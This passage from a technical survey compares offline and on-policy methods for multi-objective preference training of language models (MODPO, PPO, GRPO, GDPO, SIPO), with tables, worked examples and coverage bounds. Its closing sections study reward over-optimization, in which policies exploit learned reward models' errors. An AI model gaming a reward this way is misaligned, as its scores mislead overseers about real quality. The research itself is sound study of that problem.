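| ParetoHqD, first stage, examples chosen by weighted score | 6.74% |
| ParetoHqD, first stage, examples chosen by direction | 6.11% |
| ParetoHqD, both stages | 7.03% |

Gu and colleagues' own results are evidence against their explanation for the collapse, which is that weighted sums of rewards teach a model conflicting patterns. The supervised model's collapse rate was about the same as PPO's, even though it was trained on the whole dataset and the weights had no effect on which examples it was trained on. When ParetoHqD chose its 100 examples by weighted score, its collapse rate was only 6.74%.

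The supervised model that PPO started from is a better explanation. If it resembled the one in the table, more than a third of its answers had collapsed before reinforcement learning began. PPO apparently started with this problem and did almost nothing to fix it. The dataset may be partly responsible, since it contains many short conversational replies for a supervised model to imitate.

PPO should have been able to reduce the collapse rate if its reward models gave lower scores to collapsed answers. For example, if those answers scored 0.5 points lower than others and β was 0.2, the best KL-penalized policy would reduce the odds of a collapsed answer by a factor of e^2.5, or about 12, taking the rate from 35.74% to about 4%. The observed rate was 35.39%, so either the reward models barely penalized collapse or training barely moved the policy in this respect. That rate is an average over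 five weight vectors, though, so a rise at some weights could have hidden a fall at others.

MODPO's rate was even lower than the original Llama-2 model's. Gu and colleagues don't specify which model MODPO started from. If it was the original model, the two methods had different starting points and the comparison was unfair to PPO. If it was the supervised model, MODPO fixed a fault that PPO did not, which would count in MODPO's favor.

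The difference in collapse rates is large enough that it could explain all of MODPO's 34% lead in hypervolume. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every collapsed answer scored 0 on both objectives and that the two methods' other answers were equally good. PPO's average scores would then be about 75% of MODPO's, and its hypervolume, measured from (0, 0), about 56%. Collapsed answers don't all score 0, since a curt reply can be harmless, but PPO's hypervolume was actually 74% of MODPO's, and a weaker effect would be enough to produce that gap.

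Not every flagged answer is a failure, either. In one example, the user's last message consists only of emojis, and PPO, Rewarded Soups, multi-objective decoding and MODPO all reply with emojis. The five-word rule counts each reply as collapsed. But in another example, PPO's answer is plainly broken, repeating "What?" over and over to a user who is planning an extortion.

### How far on-policy training pulls ahead with one objective

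Single-objective experiments give a better idea of what well-run on-policy training can add. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu et al., 2024) is an early example. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen et al., 2025) cites it as evidence of a gap between offline DPO and PPO.

Lanchantin and colleagues isolated the effect of fresh responses by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varying how often they updated the model that wrote the responses to match the model in training. In the offline version, the starting model wrote all the responses, while in the online version the current model wrote new ones at every step. All versions used the same answer checker to label responses for math and the same public reward model for general instructions.

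They also tested GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a popular alternative to PPO. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average, so it needs no value model.

The table gives accuracy on a math test and scores on two general benchmarks judged by GPT-4. Lanchantin and colleagues trained separate models for math and for general instructions.

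| Method | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| DPO, responses refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 62.8 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 59.1 |

Offline DPO achieved a little over half of online DPO's improvement on Math500 and a little under half on AlpacaEval. Online DPO and GRPO performed similarly on math, and each led on some measures of general instruction following. Whether the responses were generated online or offline therefore mattered much more than the choice between the DPO and GRPO losses. Training didn't need new responses at every update, since refreshing them every 100 updates still gave 58.9 on math.

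The small prompt set may have widened the gap between offline and online DPO on general instructions. Training used 1,000 prompts, and one pass over them took 32 updates. In a full run of 1,500 updates, offline DPO would train on the same pairs about 47 times, whereas online DPO would train on new responses in every pass. Lanchantin and colleagues chose the best checkpoint on separate prompts, which limits the damage from overfitting but doesn't give offline DPO more data.

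Zhou and colleagues' safety experiment resembles this setup, because their starting model had also written the stored responses. If fresh responses had helped as much there, PPO should have clearly beaten MODPO, but MODPO was at least as good. The PPO runs may have been weak, or there may have been less room to find better responses to safety prompts, since a refusal already scores well on harmlessness. The single-objective results don't show which explanation is right, and they don't include PPO itself.

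Online training needed careful tuning, too. Lanchantin and colleagues found that DPO training was often unstable, and they reduced the instability by raising the Adam optimizer's epsilon. On math, the answers could shrink to almost nothing unless the researchers also updated the reference model during training.

### Normalizing each reward before adding them

Some tuning problems arise only with several rewards. GRPO usually adds the rewards for each response, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that this can erase differences between responses. Their method, GDPO, normalizes each reward separately within the group before adding the results.

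Suppose a model writes two responses to a prompt, and each response can score 0 or 1 on each of two rewards. The first response scores 0 on both rewards. In one case the second response scores 1 on only one reward, and in another it scores 1 on both.

| Rewards of the second response | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| (1, 1) | 0.71 | 1.41 |

In the first case the totals are 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71. In the second they are 0 and 2, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.41. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the higher-scoring response an advantage of 0.71 both times, so GRPO reinforces a response that satisfies both requirements no more strongly than one that satisfies only one. GDPO gives the response that satisfies both twice the advantage. It then rescales all the advantages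 in the batch together, which preserves their proportions.

Liu and colleagues also claim that GDPO recovers a signal when three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on the first reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the second, but with equal weights it does not. GRPO's advantages are zero because each response's total is 1. GDPO's are also zero, because the second reward is one minus the first, so the two cancel once normalized.

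Unequal weights reveal a difference that matters more for Pareto fronts. Suppose that response A scores (1, 0), response B scores (0, 1), and the first objective has weight w. These are A's advantages:

| w | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.57 |

On groups like this one, GRPO gives the same training signal toward A at any weight above 0.5, whether 0.6 or 0.9, so models trained for different trade-offs would tend to bunch together at the extremes. The advantage GDPO computes here is 0.71 × (2w − 1), which changes smoothly with the weight w.

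This flaw doesn't explain why PPO lost to MODPO, because PPO subtracts the value model's prediction and doesn't divide by the spread of rewards for each prompt. Differences in scale between rewards can still hurt PPO. Zhou and colleagues' relevance reward adds +1 or −1 for every part of a sentence, so an answer with ten parts can score anywhere from −10 to +10. If the preference score varied by only a point or two, relevance would dominate the sum even at a modest weight. In that case, putting the rewards on a common scale first might have helped PPO.

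Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool calling with two small Qwen2.5 models, rewarding correct calls and correct format, and averaged the results over five training runs. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO raised average accuracy from GRPO's 30.2% to 32.8%, and the share of correctly formatted answers from 76.3% to 80.7%. The gains with the 3-billion-parameter model were smaller. When they instead kept GRPO and left out only its division by the standard deviation, the model never learned the format.

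In a second task, models had to solve math problems in at most 4,000 tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO solved 29.4% of problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 23.1% for the same model trained with GRPO. The GDPO model also exceeded the limit less often. Accuracy on the training problems began to fall after about 400 steps with GRPO but kept rising with GDPO.

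Later results are less consistent. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tool-calling task, and GDPO scored higher than GRPO with the smaller model (33.8% to 32.6%) but lower with the larger one (35.6% to 36.3%). *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) trained models on programming problems. With a 0.6-billion-parameter model, GDPO solved 36.5% of the test problems and GRPO solved 41.5%. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the two performed equally well.

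He and colleagues suggest that this happens because, once a model has nearly mastered one objective, its rewards for that objective differ only by noise. Normalizing each objective's rewards separately magnifies the noise until it counts as much as a real difference on another objective. In their example, differences of ±0.05 become ±1.41. Their remedy, SAW, weights each reward in proportion to its standard deviation divided by its mean, so a reward that hardly varies gets little weight. Adding SAW improved GDPO's tool-calling accuracy with both models, though by only 0.2 points with the smaller one.

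SAW suits a developer who wants one model that does well on every objective. Its drawback for tracing a Pareto front is that it changes the balance between objectives during training, even if the developer multiplies its weights by a fixed w.

Liu and colleagues found another obstacle to tracing a front by varying the weights. On the math task, they kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5. The share of answers over the length limit hardly changed with either GRPO or GDPO, and it clearly rose only at 0.25. Keeping an answer short is much easier than getting it right, so the model learned to keep answers short at almost any weight.

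Rewarding short answers only if they were also correct worked better. With this reward, lowering the length weight steadily increased the share of long answers. Harmlessness may need similar treatment because refusing is easier than helping. Otherwise, a PPO front with evenly spaced weights could have large gaps. But a conditional reward is not a weighted sum of the original scores, so a fair comparison would require training MODPO with the same reward as PPO.

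### DPO and GRPO on the same Pareto rankings

Yamashita and colleagues come closest to comparing the two kinds of loss on equal terms with several objectives. They treat each test as an objective and compare programs by Pareto dominance, so one program beats another only if it passes every test the other passes and at least one more.

They used these comparisons to train with several losses. DPO-Pareto applies the DPO loss to every pair with a winner. GRPO-Pareto turns the same comparisons into advantages for GRPO's update. Their method, POLPO, maximizes the probability that all the comparisons in a group hold at once. The table gives the percentage of MBPP programming problems for which the model's answer passed every test, averaged over three training seeds.

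| Method | 0.6-billion-parameter model | 4-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, rewarded only for passing every test | 41.5 | 66.5 |
| GRPO, rewarded for the share of tests passed | 42.5 | 66.6 |
| GRPO-Pareto | 40.5 | 66.2 |
| DPO-Pareto | 39.7 | 66.3 |
| POLPO | 44.7 | 67.9 |

DPO-Pareto and GRPO-Pareto were within a point of each other at both sizes. In the coding experiments, every method sampled eight new responses per prompt and made one update before sampling again, so DPO-Pareto was fully on-policy and the comparison doesn't test offline training. Together with Lanchantin and colleagues' results, the comparison suggests that a DPO-style loss need not reduce performance much when the responses are freshly sampled. MODPO's loss is therefore unlikely to be a serious disadvantage in itself.

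The ranking of the losses also depended on the task. On IFM5, a test of following several instructions at once, DPO-Pareto satisfied every instruction for 61.0% of prompts, compared with 57.1% for the better version of GRPO and 61.3% for POLPO. On a second set of programming problems, DPO-Pareto solved 21.7% and GRPO solved 23.6%.

Pareto comparisons are limited when the goal is a whole front because, as with MO-ODPO, a model can't learn about the trade-off from a pair in which one response dominates the other. This limitation hardly matters for the goal of Yamashita and colleagues, who wanted models that meet every requirement.

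Xu and colleagues use dominance in a similar way on tool calling. They build on a method that discards any response above its group's average on one reward and below it on another. With two rewards, 88% of the discarded responses still dominated, or were dominated by, at least one other response in the group. Their method, GPDPO, adds a DPO-style loss on these pairs to the usual policy update. But the discarded responses are the ones that trade one objective for another, so a developer who wants a range of trade-offs would have reason to keep them in the main update too.

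Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization*, train agents to answer correctly with few tool calls. In the first stage, their method raises the reward when new results increase the hypervolume of the results found so far. In the second, it ranks responses by dominance and uses the weights only to order responses within a rank.

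All of these methods came out after the PPO baselines in the MODPO and ParetoHqD comparisons, so it would be unfair to fault those comparisons for leaving them out. Still, the newer methods show that on-policy training with several rewards has more room to improve than those baselines suggest. But the experiments with GDPO, SAW, POLPO and GPDPO compared on-policy methods only with one another, so they don't show how a method trained on stored pairs would have done.

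### The argument for needing less tuning

Supporters of offline training can reasonably reply that if PPO needs an expert to choose its learning rate, reward scaling and starting model, most developers will never reach the front that a perfect PPO run could. A method that works at its first settings is then the better choice, even if its theoretical best is lower. Zhou and colleagues claim that MODPO is stable in this way, and they show that its accuracy on the training labels rises much as ordinary DPO's does.

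Multi-objective training strengthens the argument because the number of tuning runs grows with the number of weight vectors. Trying every combination of three learning rates and three values of β takes nine runs for one weight vector and 99 for eleven. A developer could tune at one weight vector and reuse the settings for the others, but the best settings may differ between a model that mostly refuses and one that mostly helps.

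Even so, good training accuracy doesn't guarantee good answers, and MODPO has sensitive settings of its own. For example, it divides by w_k, the main objective's weight, which magnifies errors when that weight is small. PPO also doesn't always need delicate tuning. Lee and colleagues' PPO-based method, MAESTRO, had a better front than its closest competitor at all three learning rates they tried.

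The practical argument also supports a narrower claim than the one Zhou and colleagues make. Beating PPO at shared default settings is a good reason to try MODPO first, but it doesn't establish that training on stored pairs can produce as good a model as PPO can. A developer who trains one model for millions of users may gladly pay for the extra runs.

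## What stored preference data can and cannot teach

MODPO and PPO have the same optimum in theory, but they can still produce different models. The best policy minimizes the MODPO loss, but if the stored pairs leave something out, many other policies can have an equally low loss. The policy that training produces then depends on the starting model, the optimizer and how the network generalizes, and the derivation covers none of these.

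### The three-response example with pairs missing

In the earlier three-response example, A scored (2, 0) for helpfulness and harmlessness, B scored (0, 2) and C scored (1.5, 1.5). The reference model gave each a probability of one third, and β was 0.5. With equal weights and comparisons for all three pairs, the MODPO loss had a single minimum, at probabilities of 0.21 for A, 0.21 for B and 0.58 for C.

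If the stored data compare only A with B, the loss is lowest when A and B are equally likely, and it doesn't depend on the probability of C. With A and B equally likely and C given probability c, the expected reward on each objective is 1 + 0.5c. A policy that never writes C gets (1, 1) and the best policy gets (1.29, 1.29), but both have the same loss.

Gradient descent will reach one of these policies, but not necessarily a good one. Suppose the model has one adjustable score per response. Each update raises the score of A or B, lowers the other by the same amount, and leaves C's score unchanged. With equal weights, A and B are already equally likely, so the expected rewards stay at the reference model's (1.17, 1.17). With weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, training ends with probabilities of about 0.72 for A, 0.07 for B and 0.22 for C. Training has made C less likely,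 while the best policy for those weights would raise its probability to 0.43. The expected rewards are (1.76, 0.45), compared with (1.69, 0.74) for the best policy.

PPO does sample C, because the reference model writes it a third of the time. But PPO's reward models learned from the same A-B pairs, so they have to guess C's scores. If they score A and B correctly, PPO's optimum at equal weights depends on that guess:

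| Reward models' scores for C | Probability of C | True expected reward on each objective |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.06 | 1.03 |
| (1, 1) | 0.33 | 1.17 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 0.58 | 1.29 |
| (3, 3) | 0.96 | 1.48 |

In the last row, the reward is high, but the policy has drifted so far that its total after the KL penalty is 1.02, below the reference model's 1.17. PPO therefore improves on the reference model only if its reward models score C about right.

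A-B pairs are a poor basis for guessing C's scores. Suppose each reward model computes a weighted sum of a response's features, and C's features lie a fraction t of the way from B's to A's. The models will then score C at 2t for helpfulness and 2 − 2t for harmlessness. At equal weights, C's combined score is 1 for any t, the same as A's and B's, although its true score is 1.5. PPO therefore stays at the reference model, as MODPO did. Reward models of this kind can't learn that a response can be good at both from comparisons that only trade one quality for the other.

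### Coverage, and what each method needs

A dataset covers a policy if the responses that the policy tends to write are also reasonably common in the data. The usual measure is the largest density ratio,

$$\kappa = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

where μ is the distribution that produced the stored responses. If C made up 10% of them, κ for the best policy at equal weights would be 0.58 / 0.10, or 5.8. With only A and B in the data, it is infinite. The ratio matters because a reward estimate with a given average squared error on the data can have an error up to κ times as large on the policy's own responses.

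Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use coverage to compare DPO with reinforcement learning on a learned reward. They assume that the reference model wrote the data and that both methods learn the reward with an average squared error of ε on its responses. (DPO's reward is the one that its log-ratios imply.) If J is the KL-penalized objective, the shortfalls from the best policy are at most on the order of

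$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{DPO}}) \lesssim \kappa_{\text{all}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}, \qquad J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{RL}}) \lesssim \kappa_{\text{near}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

Here κ_all must bound the density ratio for every possible policy, while κ_near must bound it only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference model is at most 2R/β, where reward scores lie between −R and R. The bound for reinforcement learning is therefore never worse. The theorems concern a single reward, but a weighted sum with fixed weights is also a single reward, so they apply to each point on a front separately.

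Covering every policy is a very strong requirement. A policy could always produce the reference model's least likely response, so κ_all is at least one divided by that response's probability. If a 100-token response has a 50% chance at each token, its probability is about 10⁻³⁰, which makes κ_all at least about 10³⁰.

Song and colleagues also prove that DPO has no guarantee without this coverage. In their counterexample, the reference model produces only two of three possible responses. A policy can make those two slightly too unlikely, which is a small error on the data, and give the remaining probability to the third. If the implied rewards for the first two are each 0.05 too low and β is 0.5, the third gets about 9.5%, which makes the KL divergence from the reference model infinite. Reinforcement learning avoids this because it measures KL divergence on the policy's own samples and its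 reward model's scores are bounded.

Real language models give every response some probability, so the penalty would be finite, though large. At β = 0.5, the penalty for putting 9.5% on a response with a reference probability of 10⁻³⁰ would be about 3.2 points of reward. The proof also shows only that such a policy is consistent with a small training error, not that gradient descent from the reference model would end there.

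The guarantee for reinforcement learning depends on the optimizer finding the best policy for the learned reward, which the PPO baselines may not have done. The region that the data must cover can also be large. With scores between −5 and 5 and β = 0.1, it extends to a KL divergence of 100, whereas Zhou and colleagues compared models at about 15. Song and colleagues note that even a modest divergence allows exponentially large density ratios.

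The missing-pair example breaks a different assumption, that the stored data match the reference model. The reference model generates C but the stored data omit it, so the reward error on C can be large for either method, and the theorem then gives no guarantee for PPO. Zhou and colleagues' safety data fit the assumption better, because the reference model generated the stored responses.

Generalization can sometimes fill such gaps for both methods. In a simulation, Song and colleagues described 100 responses by 16 features and sampled 10,000 comparisons among the first 50. DPO and reinforcement learning both raised the probability of the best response, which was not among those 50. When the researchers removed the shared features, so that learning about one response gave no information about another, DPO raised the average probability of the unseen responses regardless of how good they were.

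### When the models are the limit

Even perfect coverage doesn't make the two methods equal. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* assumes unlimited comparisons, sampled from the reference model, and exact optimization, so missing data can't cause any of the differences in this table:

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the best policy** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
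| **Policy can't** | Reinforcement learning at least as good | Either can win |

A weak reward model loses information from the labels before reinforcement learning begins, while DPO fits the policy to the labels directly. Zhou and colleagues' PPO runs, which used linear reward models, resemble this case. With a good reward model and a weak policy, reinforcement learning can still find the best policy the network can represent, but DPO may not. Fresh samples don't always solve this problem, since the paper constructs a case where online DPO ends at the same inferior policy. If the reward model and policy have exactly the same limitations, reinforcement learning and offline DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both.

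Small experiments with GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, matched these predictions. Reinforcement learning did better than online DPO when the first half of the policy's layers were frozen and the reward model was perfect, while online DPO did better when the whole policy was trained and the reward model was weak.

The paper's second result is that, with limited data, DPO can be less accurate than learning a reward model. A reward model scores a finished response, while a policy writes one token at a time, so each token's probability has to reflect everything that might follow. If responses A and C begin with the same word, the probability of that word must account for the rewards of both. A simple reward can therefore require a complicated policy. When the reward depends on only k of d features, a reward learner that exploits this sparsity can reach a squared error on the order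 of k log d / n from n comparisons, while DPO's is at least on the order of d / n.

That proof covers only two-token responses, and the lower bound for DPO requires n to be at least on the order of d². With 4,096 features, that is about 17 million comparisons, while Zhou and colleagues' safety experiments used 10,000 pairs. The advantage may also be modest, since d would be only about 2.4 times k log d if 5% of the features mattered. Still, the predicted direction held in practice. With training sets of 1,000 to 9,000 safety comparisons, ordinary reward models pulled ahead of DPO's implied rewards as the data shrank.

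### Why several objectives make coverage harder

A multi-objective dataset needs responses that are good in several ways at once, not just in one. Gu and colleagues scored HH-RLHF for helpfulness and harmlessness and found far more responses with middling scores than with high or low ones, and few with high scores on both. Such responses become rarer with each added objective. If 5% of 160,000 responses scored high on each objective, independently of the others, about 400 would score high on two and 20 on three. The numbers would be lower if the objectives conflicted.

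This imbalance most harms methods that imitate stored responses. DPO and MODPO can learn which direction is better from a comparison of two mediocre responses, but they then depend on the model to extrapolate beyond both.

Preference labels for different objectives also tend to come from separate datasets, as Gupta and colleagues point out. MODPO trains its policy only on the pairs labeled for its main objective. If the helpfulness labels cover ordinary requests and the harmlessness labels cover dangerous ones, a policy trained with helpfulness as the main objective never trains on a dangerous request. PPO can sample answers to both kinds of prompt, but each of its reward models must score answers to some prompts unlike those it was trained on. BeaverTails avoids this problem by labeling every pair for both objectives.

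How well a dataset covers the best policy also depends on the weight vector. Suppose the stored responses in the three-response example are 45% A, 45% B and 10% C. The largest density ratio for the best policy is about 2.7 when all the weight is on helpfulness, 4.3 at weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and 5.8 at equal weights. Data written mostly by specialists cover the ends of the front better than the middle, so the same dataset can be adequate for one user's preferences and poor for another's.

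In *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured a related problem: how often the better response in a pair depends on the objective. This was true of 53.83% of pairs in BeaverTails. In HelpSteer, where responses are rated on several qualities, it was true of 11.86% of pairs with three objectives and 17.94% with five.

MODPO and DPO soups were each trained on sets of equal size in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs were conflicting. Both methods' fronts fell as the share of conflicting pairs rose, and at 90%, DPO soups was barely better than the starting model. But removing the conflicts made the fronts narrower.

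Li and colleagues blame contradictory training signals. DPO soups trains a separate model on each objective's labels, and the contradiction arises when it averages the models' parameters. If two objectives' labels are opposite on every pair, their models learn opposite changes, which largely cancel when averaged.

But a dataset can be useful even when its pairs conflict. In the three-response example, all three pairs are conflicting, and MODPO still finds the best policy when trained on all three. Labelers find A more helpful than C 62% of the time but more harmless only 18% of the time, so the frequencies show that C is slightly less helpful than A but much more harmless. Most datasets, however, have only one label per pair, which records the direction of each difference but not its size.

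### Fresh samples with the same loss

PPO and MODPO differ in both their loss and the source of their responses, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment that separated the two. They trained 770-million-parameter models with the same loss offline, on stored responses, and online, on newly sampled ones. The loss was IPO, a relative of DPO that pulls the gap between the two log-ratios toward a fixed target. An 11-billion-parameter preference model replaced human judges, and a smaller model trained on its labels ranked the new responses.

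Online training reached a higher peak on all four tasks and generally did better at the same KL divergence, even though only the offline runs had a search over settings. Its lead was larger for summarization and helpfulness than for harmlessness and general chat. The smaller lead on harmlessness fits the idea that safety prompts leave less room for improvement, which could help explain why MODPO kept up with PPO there.

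Next, Tang and colleagues saved all the pairs from an online run, shuffled them and used them for offline training. The shuffled data contained exactly the same responses as the online run, but on most tasks training on them worked little better than training on the original stored data. Coverage alone therefore didn't explain the gap between online and offline training under this loss. The order of the pairs mattered because each pair in the online run came from the current model, though light shuffling did no harm. Later DPO experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues showed the same pattern, with online training doing clearly better even when it didn't use new responses at every update.

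The result changed with the loss. When Tang and colleagues instead trained the model to imitate the winning response in each pair, shuffled online data worked about as well as true online training. Under the IPO loss, shuffled data also came closer to online training on two of the three tasks as models got larger. The gap between ordinary stored data and online training closed more slowly.

Better stored responses were not a substitute for fresh ones. Training on pairs written entirely by the final, well-trained online model improved only slightly on the starting model, while pairs that included one of the starting model's own responses worked better. For a loss that compares responses, closeness to the current model seems to matter more than quality. The online runs also had a data problem, the same one that makes C difficult to score. The preference model became less accurate the further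 the policy drifted, so the problem gets worse as training succeeds.

In these experiments, fresh samples also came with new labels from the preference model. Song and colleagues isolated the effect of fresh samples with HyPO, which applies the DPO loss to stored pairs and samples new responses only to measure and penalize KL divergence, so these responses need no preference labels. The table gives results on Reddit summaries, judged by GPT-4 and averaged over three seeds.

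| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

Some of the benefit of on-policy sampling therefore comes from keeping the policy close to the reference model, which requires no new information about response quality. HyPO still had a lower win rate than those published for PPO, and Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalize better than the one implicit in DPO.

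### Fresh samples for several objectives

ParetoHqD's second stage moved the front outward. A change of loss can't explain this, because both stages use the same supervised loss, and fewer broken answers can't either, because the collapse rate rose slightly. But the second stage also adds training and a new round of selection by the reward models that later score the results. Gu and colleagues didn't test a second stage with 50 more stored examples, and they show the improvement only in a plot.

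Li and colleagues ran a closer control. Their method, SIPO, starts with one DPO model per objective and combines the models' predictions to write new responses to prompts with conflicting pairs. The models then generate a critique of each response and revise it. SIPO keeps a response only if the DPO models' implied rewards rank it above both stored responses on every objective. A final round of DPO trains each model to prefer the new response to the stored ones, with an added loss term for imitating the new response.

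SIPO's fronts were well ahead of those of MODPO, DPO soups and DPO loss weighting on BeaverTails and HelpSteer. On BeaverTails, it raised the helpfulness reward by an average of 2.1 and the harmlessness reward by an average of 3.0. When Li and colleagues ran the final round on the original stored pairs instead, they got the worst results of all the versions they compared. The improvement therefore came from the new responses, not from more training alone.

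However, the responses had to be well chosen. Replacing the filter with random selection lowered the fronts considerably. SIPO also brought no improvement when the stored pairs had no conflicts.

SIPO's filter relies on rewards the models learned from the stored labels, so it adds no new human judgments and can repeat the models' mistakes. On BeaverTails, the selected responses were much more harmless than the stored ones but averaged 0.4 points lower in helpfulness than the more helpful stored responses. The filter was meant to select only responses that were better on both objectives, but many of those it selected probably were not.

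The filter would also reject C in the three-response example, because A is more helpful than C and B is more harmless. SIPO is designed to find responses that push the front outward, and it can discard a good compromise that the stored data lack. PPO has no such filter and could learn to write C if its reward models scored C correctly, but Li and colleagues didn't include PPO in their comparison.

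## Whether the ranking holds under a different scorer

Almost every front described so far was measured with reward models, often the same ones used in training. A model can therefore score well by learning the scorer's mistakes. Some methods have more opportunity to do this than others, so a different scorer could change the ranking.

PPO has the most opportunity to exploit reward model errors, because it moves toward any response that scores well, including those the reward model overrates. RiC is trained with the scores as labels and then generates text meant to match high target scores. MODPO uses reward models only to compute margins on stored responses, so it has little chance to exploit new errors.

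| Scorer | Comparisons that used it | Methods it can favor |
|---|---|---|
| Reward models used in training | Gu and colleagues; Zhou and colleagues on question answering; Lee and colleagues in their main results | Those that optimize or imitate the scores, such as PPO and RiC |
| Oracle models that supplied the labels | Zhou and colleagues on simulated safety labels | Those that fit the labels most closely |
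| Held-out reward models | Lee and colleagues in a re-scoring test | Those whose training scorer had similar biases |
| Language-model judges | Zhou and colleagues on human safety labels; Gupta and colleagues | Those that write longer or more confident answers |
| People | Cheng and colleagues | Those whose answers appeal on a quick reading |

A formula from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gives a sense of how large the first effect can be. If a scorer's errors are independent of the true reward and both are normally distributed, only part of a response's measured lead over the average is real. The real share is

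$$\frac{\text{Var(true reward)}}{\text{Var(true reward)} + \text{Var(error)}}$$

If the scorer's error variance is a quarter of the true reward's variance, 80% of the gain from selecting responses by their score is true reward. A method that picks responses scoring 2 points above average on this scorer gains 1.6 points of true reward. A second method might gain the same 1.6 points by learning from labels whose errors are independent of the scorer's. Its measured gain would be 1.6, so the first method would appear to lead by 0.4 points even though the two are tied in true reward.

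By this reasoning, grading with a scorer used in training should have favored PPO over MODPO. MODPO still did better on Gu and colleagues' assistant task and on Zhou and colleagues' question answering, so the choice of scorer probably doesn't explain its lead. But a poorly trained PPO model may not have optimized for the scorer enough to benefit from its errors. In question answering, the margins used to train MODPO also came from the reward models that graded it.

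In the simulated safety experiment, neither method could query the oracle models, but the oracles had supplied the labels, so a method could score higher by reproducing their quirks. MODPO could fit those labels more closely than PPO's linear reward models could, so any resulting bias probably favored MODPO.

### Proxy reward and true reward

Reward over-optimization happens when a model's score on a learned reward model keeps rising while the quality of its answers stalls or falls. Gao and colleagues measured it in 2022 with GPT-3 models. They used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead of human labelers to mark the better response in 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's proxy and gold scores.

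The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. For PPO, the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL divergence from the starting policy}}$$

where α and β_RL are fitted constants (β_RL is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty). The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β_RL − 1). With made-up values of α = 1 and β_RL = 0.4, it gives these gold scores:

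| KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.52 |
| 20 | 1.79 |
| 50 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0.79 |

The policies at divergences of 5 and 50 are about equally good. But Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores eventually grow roughly in proportion to d, the square root of the divergence. On that basis, the second policy's proxy score would be about three times the first's, and a front plotted from proxy scores would show a large improvement between them.

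Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold score that training could reach. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A KL penalty acted like early stopping, limiting how far the policy drifted without raising the gold score for the same drift. They caution that the KL result may depend on their PPO settings.

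"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also warns against using KL divergence to compare how much different algorithms have optimized. In its experiments, PPO needed far more divergence than best-of-n sampling to optimize the reward model to the same degree. Zhou and colleagues compared MODPO and PPO at similar divergences, which is a fair way to compare the reward each achieves at a given divergence but doesn't guarantee that the two had exploited their reward models equally.

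### Over-optimization without a separate reward model

DPO's results can get worse as training continues, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries. They used DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, at seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

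For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the models drifted further. With weak penalties, most runs peaked within the first quarter of an epoch. The smallest model got worse almost immediately, while the largest held up better, especially with IPO. Gao and colleagues' curve for PPO fitted the win rates well, even though these methods don't query a reward model.

For DPO and SLiC, a model's accuracy at ranking labeled pairs was almost unrelated to how often its summaries won. This weakens one piece of evidence for MODPO's stability, that its accuracy on the training labels rises much as DPO's does. The fronts wouldn't show a decline late in training, because Zhou and colleagues plotted only the best checkpoints.

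Both studies are fairly old, but later work has found similar problems. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the rise and fall as common to DPO-type methods. Its variant of DPO adjusts the penalty for each pair and reaches a higher peak. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), PPO did worse than DPO, which the paper attributes to severe over-optimization. It describes DPO's problem as a different one, overfitting to the stored pairs.

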